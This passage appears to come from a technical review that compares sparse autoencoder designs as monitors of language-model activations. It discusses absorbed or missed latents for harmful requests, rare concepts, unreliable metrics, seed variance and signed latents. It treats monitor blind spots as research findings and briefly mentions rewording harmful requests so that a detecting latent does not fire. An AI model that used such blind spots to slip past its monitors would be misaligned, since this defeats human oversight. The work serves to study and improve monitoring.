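Training can find a sparser solution with the same reconstruction. The weapons latent's decoder direction can point along h + w, so that it reconstructs the whole activation alone. The general latent can compare activations with the pattern h − w instead of h. Its score is then 1 on other harmful requests and 0 on weapons requests:

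(h − w)·h = 1

(h − w)·(h + w) = 1 − 1 = 0

Suppose 1,000 harmful requests include 300 about weapons, 200 about fraud and 150 about drugs. If the weapons latent absorbs its cases, the general latent for harmful requests has a recall of 70%. If latents for fraud and drugs do the same, its recall falls to 35%, though its precision is still perfect. The general latent is likely to miss common, distinctive kinds of request, because those are the most likely to have their own latents.

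An alarm on the whole group of latents would catch these cases. Reading the general latent's pre-activation might not, because it is exactly zero in this example, whereas it was nonzero in most of the absorbed cases that Zhang and colleagues examined.

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but has room for more specific latents, which can cause absorption. Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by training several nested dictionaries together, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. *SynthSAEBench* used the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents and the full 4,096. If the general latent is among the first 128 and the weapons latent is not, the smallest dictionary can reconstruct h only with the general latent. If that latent did not fire on weapons requests, it would add an error of 1 on each of them, so training favors keeping it active.

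Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 in *SynthSAEBench* and kept their lead when the researchers made the concept hierarchies deeper. This happened even though their smallest nested dictionary is very narrow, which one would expect to cause some hedging. They reconstructed their inputs less well than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, so choosing by reconstruction alone would have ruled out the design with the best detection.

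### Rare concepts

Good average scores can hide poor detection of rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues created data in which the most common concept appeared about 6% of the time and the rarest about once in 300,000. TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all of the recovered concepts were among the most frequent. Each autoencoder had as many latents as there were concepts, so a shortage of latents does not explain the missed concepts.

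Vafaii and colleagues measured performance on rare concepts separately on the *SynthSAEBench* data, using dictionaries with 16,384 latents. Their Rare F1 score is the average F1 for the least frequent quarter of the concepts. Their own method, BeFOND, scored higher than BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and the other designs they tested.

BeFOND estimates the probability that each latent is active without using an encoder. It revises these estimates repeatedly, lowering a latent's estimate when other active latents already account for the evidence. For example, wet grass suggests rain or a sprinkler, but if the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely.

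BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's updates to remove differences in learning speed between rare and common concepts. In ordinary gradient descent, a latent's average update is proportional to how often it is active, so rare concepts are learned slowly. If a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of its rank, the slowest direction among 16,384 concepts takes at least 128 times as long to learn as the fastest. With Adam, the optimiser used for many SAEs, the ratio is at least 11. The derivation assumes that the estimates of which latents are active stay fixed during each update.

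The experiment supports this explanation. BeFOND reached a Rare F1 of 0.280 after 1,000 updates, while two versions with ordinary gradient updates scored lower even after 100,000. However, BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK and used 200 rounds of revision per activation in the synthetic tests.

Even the rarest concepts in *SynthSAEBench* are common compared with many safety concerns. A concept that appears in 1 of every 2,000 activations occurs about 100,000 times in a standard training run of 200 million activations, while one that appears once in a million would occur 200 times.

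### Random baselines and the reliability of standard metrics

For real language models, researchers have to rely on indirect measures of dictionary quality. Korznikov and colleagues tested several of these by training dictionaries in which some parts kept random values. One version had random decoder directions and another had random encoder patterns. In a third, the decoder directions could move only slightly from a random start, to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The results for BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, were:

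| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of one selected latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The accuracy column shows how well a classifier could detect a concept from a single latent chosen using labelled examples, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without affecting others. Written descriptions also predicted when latents fired almost as accurately for the version with a nearly random decoder (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90).

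Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they say the baselines match trained dictionaries. In 30 comparisons across models and layers, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 for single-latent accuracy and 20 for causal editing, though the differences were often small. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance. A safety team that searches a dictionary for its best "deception" latent should test that latent on new examples and compare it with the best one from a partly random dictionary of the same size.

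Some of the metrics are unreliable. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, using 35 dictionaries trained on *SynthSAEBench* data and one constructed to be perfect. One metric, spurious correlation removal, measures whether deleting latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant concept. The perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the trained ones on this metric. When the test deleted 500 latents, dictionaries with better directions tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). Another metric, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether deleting a concept's latents harms only the classifier for that concept. At its usual setting, it had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03).

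Sparse probing, which detects concepts with classifiers that use only a few latents, was more reliable. Its correlation with MCC was as high as 0.87 for some tasks. But when classifiers could use 16 latents per concept, their accuracy was above 99% for almost every dictionary, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test could therefore identify poor dictionaries but not distinguish between good ones.

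Random variation also limits what these metrics can show. For the usual single-latent test, which uses five datasets, Chanin estimated that scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The best partly random dictionary in the table scored 0.029 below the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the variation by averaging three runs, but the similar scores may still partly reflect an imprecise test. A newer version with 113 datasets can distinguish scores that differ by 0.004, so it would give a better comparison with the random baselines.

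### Limits of linear synthetic data

In all of these synthetic datasets, each concept is a single direction, so the tests can't show how a rule handles days of the week arranged in a circle or a form of refusal that varies along several axes. Concept strengths are also never negative, so no axis has a different concept at each end. As a result, signed latents have no advantage on this data, and the tests can't show what a dictionary loses by discarding negative scores.

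The results also depend on settings that nobody knows for real models, such as the number of concepts and how strongly they correlate. *SynthSAEBench* treats its data as a minimum test and argues that a design that fails when every concept is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This holds only if the synthetic data is no harder than real data in other ways. By the paper's formula, even ten trillion concepts would overlap less in a model with 6,000 dimensions than the benchmark's 16,384 concepts do in 768 dimensions. A design that fails on the benchmark because of this overlap might do better on a large language model.

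The artificial activations also don't come from text, so researchers can't use them to test whether a person would label a latent correctly, or whether someone could reword a harmful request to keep the latent that detects it from activating.

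## Dictionaries with different rules trained on the same language model

Researchers can train several dictionaries on the same activations from a real language model, changing only the activation function or sparsity rule. They then score each dictionary on tests with labelled concepts and count how many latents in one dictionary have a close match in another.

### Seven designs under one recipe

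*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) trained dictionaries with all five common rules, as well as Matryoshka SAEs and SAEs with p-annealing, which starts from an L1 penalty and gradually brings it closer to a count of active latents. It used about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and six target L0 values from 20 to 640, on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, for a total of 252 combinations. Every dictionary was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate and normalisation.

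The main results for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents were:

| Test | Result by design |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK best, then TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing, ReLU |
| Reconstruction, L0 from 100 to 500 | Most designs about equal, p-annealing and ReLU behind |
| Detection with one latent | Narrow range of scores; Matryoshka best at usual L0, ReLU best above 200 |
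| Absorption | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst, p-annealing ahead of Gated |
| Spurious correlation removal | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |

The detection test (sparse probing) used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession, the language of a document or the topic of a news article. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues chose the latent whose average reading differed most between examples with and without the concept, and fitted a classifier to it. A classifier that used a single number from the raw activation scored 0.65, and every design clearly beat it. The designs' scores were close together, and ReLU, which reconstructed activations worst, scored best at an L0 above 200.

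Each combination had only one dictionary, so these results don't directly measure how much scores vary between runs. Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 on the usual version of this test to be ranked, which suggests that most of the differences between designs are too small. Beating another design at all six L0 values is better evidence. If two designs were equally good and the noise at each L0 were independent, one would win all six comparisons by chance about 1 time in 32. But seven designs form 21 pairs, so one such sweep on a given test would not be surprising.

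The rule made more difference to how well the dictionaries separated concepts. Matryoshka SAEs beat the other designs by 30% to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. The absorption result deserves more weight, because Chanin found spurious correlation removal unreliable on synthetic data. It also fits the mechanism, since absorption worsened under every design as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but only slightly under Matryoshka. The absorption test covers only the first letters of words, so it doesn't measure how often a latent for fraud or weapons has the same problem.

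Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption is often partial. The general latent still fires, but weakly, and several other latents carry the rest of the signal. An alarm that triggers on any activation above zero would catch these cases, but one with its threshold at a high percentile might miss them.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents the tested concepts less well. A ranking of rules on one language model may therefore not hold on another.

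### Averages that hide the busiest latents

*SAEBench* also scores how accurately written descriptions predict when latents fire, and averages the scores of 1,000 live latents with equal weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that equal weights hide a problem. They re-evaluated hundreds of dictionaries, including those from *SAEBench*, and measured each latent's dominance, which is its share of the sum of all readings on an input.

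In the median dictionary, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total reading, and in some dictionaries they supplied more than 30%. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret than the rest and more often had near-duplicates in the same dictionary. Dominance also tended to rise as L0 fell, as it did in 17 of 18 combinations of design and width on GPT-2 small. When two designs have different L0 values, a difference in the quality of the latents that fire most often may therefore come from L0 rather than from the rule.

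A latent for a rare safety concept will seldom be dominant, so this finding matters less for monitoring than for explaining a model's whole computation. Another of their points matters more for monitoring. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles, together about one token in 10,000. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so a test on that sample can't reveal that the latent has two meanings. A comparison of designs could miss such latents under every rule.

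### How much changes with the random start

Before attributing a missing concept to a dictionary's rule, we need to know how often another dictionary trained with the same rule would also miss it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

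Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average similarity within pairs, once using the encoder patterns and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this definition, the dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

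Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The latents that fired most often tended to recur in every run, and those that fired least often tended to appear in only one, although the pattern in between was uneven. This makes it harder to monitor rare concepts, which a safety team is most likely to care about.

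The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary fired on short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. The second dictionary may still have represented those citations through several other latents, so a missing counterpart doesn't prove that the concept is unreadable.

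Given these figures, a comparison of two rules should use several dictionaries per rule. Suppose each rule has a 60% chance of producing a good latent for veiled threats. If we train one dictionary with each rule, there is a 48% chance that only one dictionary will have the latent, even though the rules are equally good. With five dictionaries per rule, there is less than a 0.2% chance that all five dictionaries from one rule would have the latent and none from the other would.

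Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between runs fell with more latents and a higher k, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more between runs than TopK dictionaries, even at similar sparsity.

### Agreement between rules

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how a small Qwen model changes when reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, trains it to solve mathematics problems. To check their main result, they trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries on the same activations and compared the learned directions. From each dictionary, they took the latents whose readings had grown most during reinforcement learning and looked for the most similar directions in the others.

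The three designs with a fixed budget agreed with each other at a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with about 0.05 for random directions. ReLU and JumpReLU agreed with each other at 0.81, but hardly at all with the fixed-budget designs. This second result is weak evidence about the rules, because L0 was above 5,000 in the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries and 32 in the TopK one. Under any rule, thousands of active latents can reconstruct an activation in ways that 32 can't. Du and colleagues limit their claims about matching latents to the sparse designs.

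An agreement of 0.30 is well above chance but far below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match. Changing only the random seed can produce similarities this low, so the figure doesn't show that the rule changes most of the directions. Delisle and Tan matched the 50 most important latents of one TopK dictionary with those of another that differed only in its seed, and found similarities of about 0.18 on GPT-2 and 0.27 on Pythia-1.4B. We can't subtract these figures from 0.30 to measure the rule's effect, because the models and the choice of latents differ.

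The overall finding was more consistent across dictionaries than the individual directions were. Under every design, reinforcement learning strengthened latents for formatting, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical notation, and weakened latents for the content of the problems. Two dictionaries can therefore support the same broad conclusion even when the latent used for an alarm in one has no equivalent in the other.

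### A dominant direction and the choice of penalty

On models such as GPT-2, the latents whose removal most harms the model's predictions seldom recur between TopK runs, because many of them jointly reconstruct the dominant direction in the activations. Delisle and Tan repeated their comparison of rules with five runs per rule and L0 between 58 and 65. These percentages of latents had a close match in another run:

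| Model | Rule | All live latents | 50 most important | 50 most important, dominant direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | TopK | 46.5 | 5.8 | 79.1 |
| GPT-2 | BatchTopK | 43.2 | 15.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-2 | ReLU with L1 | 75.3 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TopK | 49.9 | 6.4 | 95.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | BatchTopK | 54.7 | 32.3 | 92.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ReLU with L1 | 71.0 | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 58.3 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
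| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 60.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU with L1 | 73.8 | 98.1 | 98.2 |

For the last column, Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction from every activation before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. On Qwen, this nearly eliminated the gap between the rules among the most important latents, so the rule's large apparent effect depended on how the researchers had prepared the activations. On Gemma-2-2B, where the direction accounts for less of the variance, the gap was small even without the subtraction.

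ReLU still had an advantage among all live latents after the researchers removed the direction. On GPT-2, 82% of its latents still had a match, compared with 44% for TopK. The L1 penalty seems to explain at least part of this difference. When Delisle and Tan kept TopK and added a moderate L1 penalty on its readings, agreement on GPT-2 rose from 6% to 95% among the 50 most important latents and from 46% to 57% among all latents. L0 and the reconstruction error barely changed, so someone who wants a more repeatable dictionary can keep TopK and add an L1 penalty.

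A repeatable dictionary doesn't necessarily cover more concepts. With a very strong penalty on Pythia-1.4B, 93% of the latents recurred, but only about eight were active per token, and the dictionary missed 54% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The main experiments counted a latent as live only if it fired on more than about one token in 1,000, so they show little about rare concepts, where Paulo and Belrose found the least agreement.

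The dominant direction harms monitoring most on the few tokens where it is extremely strong, which made up between 1.4% and 2.9% of tokens in the three models examined. On these tokens, TopK filled about 63 of its 64 places with latents that partly aligned with the direction, leaving almost none for other latents. Most concepts also appear on other tokens, so the loss may be small. In four text-classification tasks with 20 latents per classifier, removing the direction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

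### When the recipe changes with the rule

Many published dictionaries differ in far more than their rule. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to one word and its variants, because these are easy to match across dictionaries. They removed a latent's contribution from the activation and measured how much worse the model predicted that word and how far the disturbance spread to later layers.

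One comparison used 627 words matched between BatchTopK dictionaries from an independent developer and the JumpReLU dictionaries in Google's Gemma Scope collection. Removing the BatchTopK latents did more damage, but the dictionaries also differed in width and training recipe. In a controlled comparison with the same layer, number of latents and developer, removing JumpReLU latents did more damage than removing TopK latents.

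Cho and colleagues treat this as a reversal and conclude that the activation function alone can't explain the first result, which leaves the training recipe as the remaining explanation. The recipe is a plausible cause, but the two results don't contradict each other, because the first comparison used BatchTopK and the second used TopK. If BatchTopK latents matter more than JumpReLU latents, and JumpReLU latents more than TopK latents, the activation functions alone would explain both results. The controlled comparison was also small, with 142 latents from one early layer and a p-value of 0.036 for the average effect. A controlled test of BatchTopK against JumpReLU would better distinguish the effect of the activation function from that of the recipe.

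Cho and colleagues also found an apparent gap between two sets of dictionaries that came mostly from the method of counting. When they identified single-word latents by their readings, the share of such latents was 46 times as large in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B as in the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. The developers of Llama Scope had trained with TopK and then converted the dictionaries to JumpReLU, which altered the readings. When Cho and colleagues instead compared decoder directions with the model's own vectors for words, 0.27% of the Llama latents qualified, against 0.26% to 0.96% per layer for Gemma.

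They also applied the second method to *SAEBench* dictionaries with 16,384 latents. Five designs had between 150 and 162 single-word latents each, while Gated had 63 and p-annealing 68. The method considers only the top 1% of latents by one criterion, which caps each count at about 164, so the similarity of the five is less informative than it looks. The low counts for Gated and p-annealing are more informative, because under the same recipe more than half of their top candidates did not point clearly enough towards any word.

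### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers should train all the dictionaries on the same activations, in the same order and for the same number of tokens, since longer training alone increases agreement between runs. They should also prepare the activations the same way for each dictionary. OpenAI's published GPT-2 dictionaries, for example, rescale every token's activation first. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance these dictionaries missed, both overall and outside the dominant direction. The share missed outside that direction was 10.9 times the overall share on the original scale, but only 1.03 times on the rescaled one. The dictionaries should also have the same number of latents, because width affects both absorption and agreement.

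L0 is harder to match because penalised designs reach a target only through trial and error, and small misses can matter. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the Gated penalty from 7 to 8 lowered L0 from about 70 to 58, and agreement among the most important latents rose from 15% to 77%. Training each design at several L0 values and comparing whole curves, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend, is safer and avoids favouring a design that happens to work best at one chosen L0. L0 should be measured with the rule the monitor will use, which for BatchTopK is a fixed threshold.

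Researchers need to treat dead latents the same way under every rule, because otherwise they can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the treatment. Karvonen and colleagues initialized every decoder as the transpose of its encoder and found that this was important for keeping latents alive. When no single treatment suits every rule, researchers can report the number of live latents in each dictionary and compare dictionaries with similar numbers.

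Finally, each rule needs several random seeds so that agreement between rules can be compared with agreement between seeds of one rule. Using the same seed for every dictionary can make them look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they suspect this is why other researchers could match latents so well between layers. For monitoring, the most useful result would be the share of seeds under each rule that produce a readable latent for a given concept. If that share were 60% under every rule, training a second dictionary would help more than changing the rule.

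## Experiments with dictionaries that allow negative readings

All seven designs compared in *SAEBench* set negative pre-activations to zero, so ranking them can't show what a dictionary loses by doing this. Zhu and colleagues expect such a dictionary to split a concept with two opposite poles between two latents, or to represent only one pole. A dictionary of the same size with signed latents, whose readings can be negative, should then cover more concepts.

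### When a dictionary splits a concept or loses a pole

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tested dictionaries on artificial activations with 128 two-ended concepts in 512 dimensions. When a concept was present, it was positive 70% of the time, and its negative values were usually weaker. A Gated dictionary with 256 latents could use two per concept, and it measured both poles accurately. A Gated dictionary with 128 latents had 30% higher reconstruction error, and its readings contained almost no information about the strength of the negative pole. That pole was the rarer and weaker one, but it could be the one that matters in a safety setting. A signed dictionary with 128 latents matched the reconstruction error of the 256-latent Gated one to within 0.1%. It needed half as many latents, which is the largest possible reduction, because every concept in this data had two poles.

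Dictionaries for real language models contain pairs of opposite latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) searched JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries for pairs of latents whose encoder patterns and decoder directions were both nearly opposite. Each pair's score was the product of the two cosine similarities, so a perfectly opposite pair scores 1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Scores rose strongly with firing frequency, so latents for rare concepts were much less likely to have an opposite partner.

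A pair of opposite latents may represent a single concept rather than two opposed ones. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, traces frequent pairs to the training objective, using data that vary along a single line. Suppose a quantity is 0, 1 or 2, each on a third of tokens. With the offset b at 0, one latent can reconstruct it with an average reading of 1. With b at 1, two opposite latents can reconstruct it with an average total reading of only 2/3, so the L1 penalty is lower with the pair. If the quantity is 0 on more than half of tokens, the penalty is lower with b at 0 and one latent. A common concept with only one pole can therefore get two latents, so counting pairs would overstate how many concepts have two poles.

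### AbsTopK on four language models

Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, with TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Each dictionary had 16 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, and k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions, between 51 and 256. AbsTopK reconstructed activations with less error at most sparsity levels. In one example, a single latent had a positive reading on "man" and a negative one on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

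For monitoring, the most relevant test is sparse probing. The accuracies were:

| Model and layer | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 14 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
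| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

AbsTopK came first in six of the eight rows here and last in the other two, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as better across the whole set of tasks. Its average was 0.68, compared with 0.66 for TopK and 0.67 for JumpReLU. By Chanin's margin of 0.035 for the single-latent version of this test, AbsTopK beat TopK in four rows and lost in one, and the differences in the other three were within the margin.

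The test also favours signed latents, because a latent that is positive for nurses and negative for professors gives the classifier as much information as two non-negative latents but counts as one. This advantage would matter less in practice, since a monitor can track two latents almost as easily as one.

Zhu and colleagues also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour. They set a latent to a fixed value while the model ran, then measured safety on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Higher scores are better on both. They compared the dictionaries with difference in means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it.

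| Model and layer | Test | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
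| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16 | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK beat the other two dictionaries in every row, usually by one to three points. Difference in means had a better safety score than AbsTopK in three of the four settings. These results are about steering the model's behaviour, and a latent that steers well may still detect harmful requests poorly.

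### A signed version of the Gated SAE

The Sign-Aware Gated SAE replaces the fixed budget of AbsTopK with learned thresholds. It compares x − b with each latent's decoder direction to get one score, then rescales and shifts that score. The latent fires positively if the result is above an upper threshold and negatively if it is below a lower one. The reading is zero in the dead zone between them. As in an ordinary Gated SAE, the sparsity penalty doesn't shrink the readings. With a dead zone from −1 to 1, the earlier example (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.5) becomes (3.0, 1.2, 0, −2.5).

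Both poles use the same decoder direction, which a negative reading subtracts instead of adding. If a share p of all concepts belong to exactly opposed pairs, a non-negative dictionary with H latents could therefore shrink to

H(1 − p/2)

latents. With H = 32,768 and p = 10%, that is about 31,130. Each signed latent needs three extra parameters, so the smaller dictionary saves parameters only if (1 − p/2)(d + 3) is less than d, where d is the length of the activation. This requires p to exceed 6/(d + 3), or 0.29% for an activation of 2,048 numbers.

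The researchers trained dictionaries on three sites in a middle layer of Pythia-1B and of SmolLM3-3B: the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP block, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between layers. They used three random seeds per setting and compared a signed dictionary of 16,384 latents with Gated dictionaries of 32,768 and 16,384 latents. The table shows the signed dictionary's result minus the Gated one's at an L0 of 64. R² is the share of variance explained.

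| Model and site | R², Gated twice as wide | Dead share, Gated twice as wide | R², same width | Dead share, same width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | −0.735 | +0.017 | −0.476 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −0.349 | −0.008 | −0.262 |
| Pythia-1B, residual | +0.0005 | −0.543 | +0.0001 | −0.019 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | −0.820 | +0.013 | −0.518 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −0.622 | −0.006 | −0.568 |
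| SmolLM3-3B, residual | −0.001 | −0.413 | −0.002 | +0.102 |

The signed dictionary's share of dead latents was 0.35 to 0.82 lower than that of the Gated dictionary twice its width, and its R² was at most 0.008 lower. But this doesn't show that each signed latent replaced two Gated latents. According to the formula, a dictionary can be halved without loss only if p = 1, meaning that every concept has an opposite.

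Dead latents explain the result better. On Pythia's MLP output, 74% of the wide Gated dictionary's latents were dead, leaving about 8,600 live ones, while nearly all 16,384 signed latents were alive. Doubling the Gated dictionary's width also hardly changed its reconstruction at this site, so matching the wider version was a weak test. Comparing dictionaries of equal width better isolates the effect of signs. In that comparison, signed latents clearly improved reconstruction at the two MLP sites, but elsewhere they made little difference or slightly worsened it.

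Full-width signed dictionaries worked at five of the six sites but failed on SmolLM3's residual stream. At an L0 of 64, their average R² there was about zero, no better than always guessing the mean activation, while every other design explained at least 99% of the variance. At other sparsity levels, R² fell as low as −4.3.

Training kept the thresholds fixed for the first 80,000 steps, and the failures typically began within about ten steps of the thresholds being released. Half-width runs also failed at this site unless training reset the thresholds of dead latents when it reinitialised them, so width alone was not the cause. No run with these resets collapsed, although a few full-width ones became less accurate. The researchers recommend the resets. They also recommend using the same threshold size and scale for both signs, which worked as well as using separate ones.

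### Whether the two sides have opposite meanings

The argument for signed latents started from opposed concepts, so the researchers checked whether the two sides of trained latents had opposite meanings. They sampled 150 half-width signed latents that fired on both sides, 25 from each site. For each side they collected 12 passages, 8 with the strongest readings and 4 chosen at random from those where the latent fired. Two language-model judges, which were not told which design a latent came from, described each side and then classified how the two sides were related.

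Of the 135 signed latents on which the judges reached a consensus, they found a coherent opposition in 2, or 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4.7%. One of the rare exceptions contrasted concrete, countable plural nouns with abstract ones. The judges found no oppositions among random pairings of sides from different latents, and the difference was not statistically significant. In most cases they considered the two sides unrelated:

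| Items judged | Share with unrelated sides |
|---|---|
| Sign-Aware Gated latents | 64% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Nearly opposite pairs of Gated latents | 63% |
| Random pairings | 65% |

Nameable opposition was rare in every design tested, including the non-negative one. The judges' agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and they recognised a relationship only 75% of the time when shown two sets of passages from the same side of one latent. But even if they missed half of all real oppositions, the true share would be only about 3%. Both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36% of the signed latents.

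Larger models might give different results, and so might wider dictionaries, where fewer concepts have to share a latent. The researchers had predicted that signed latents would show more opposition than random pairings, and they limited their claims after the audit contradicted this. The audit result also weakens the man–woman example from AbsTopK, which shows that latents with opposed readings exist but not that they are typical.

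Training favours pairing concepts that point in opposite directions, regardless of their meaning. If two equally common concepts never appear together and their directions have cosine similarity c, the best single direction for both loses a share (1 + c)/2 of their squared strength. This share is zero for exact opposites, a quarter when c = −0.5, and half for perpendicular concepts. If a model stores two unrelated concepts in opposite directions, as the toy networks did, a signed latent can therefore combine them without increasing reconstruction error.

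### One latent that steers in two directions

The same latents did have opposite effects on the model's predictions. The researchers set each latent to a strongly positive and then a strongly negative reading, and recorded how each setting changed the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. Their score is 1 if the two sets of changes are exact opposites and −1 if they are the same.

Signed latents scored 0.83 on average, with site averages from 0.52 to 0.97, and AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Pushing the model both ways along random directions of equal length produced scores of −0.35 to −0.49, because both pushes disrupted its predictions in similar ways. Pushing along each latent of a nearly opposite Gated pair in turn produced scores of −0.38 to −0.71, so these pairs did not act as opposite directions of a single control.

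In steering, one signed latent did something that the pairs of non-negative latents did not. This is compatible with the audit, because a direction can raise the probability of one set of tokens and lower that of another without either set forming a concept that a person would name. The experiment provides little evidence about detection, where the operator needs to know what a reading indicates and how often the latent misses it.

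### Why another study found worse reconstruction

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations worse than TopK, contrary to Zhu and colleagues. They used dictionaries with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. They also measured stability by training each design several times and matching latents between runs. For each input, they divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either.

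| Model | Design | Reconstruction error | Active latents shared between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 40% |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 53% |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 38% |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 52% |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 52% |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 59% |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 36% |

The iSAE (identifiable SAE), the paper's own design, adds a penalty to AbsTopK for overlap between the decoder directions of latents that compete on the same input, because overlapping directions let different sets of latents reconstruct an activation almost equally well. The iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its readings five times, taking into account which other latents are active.

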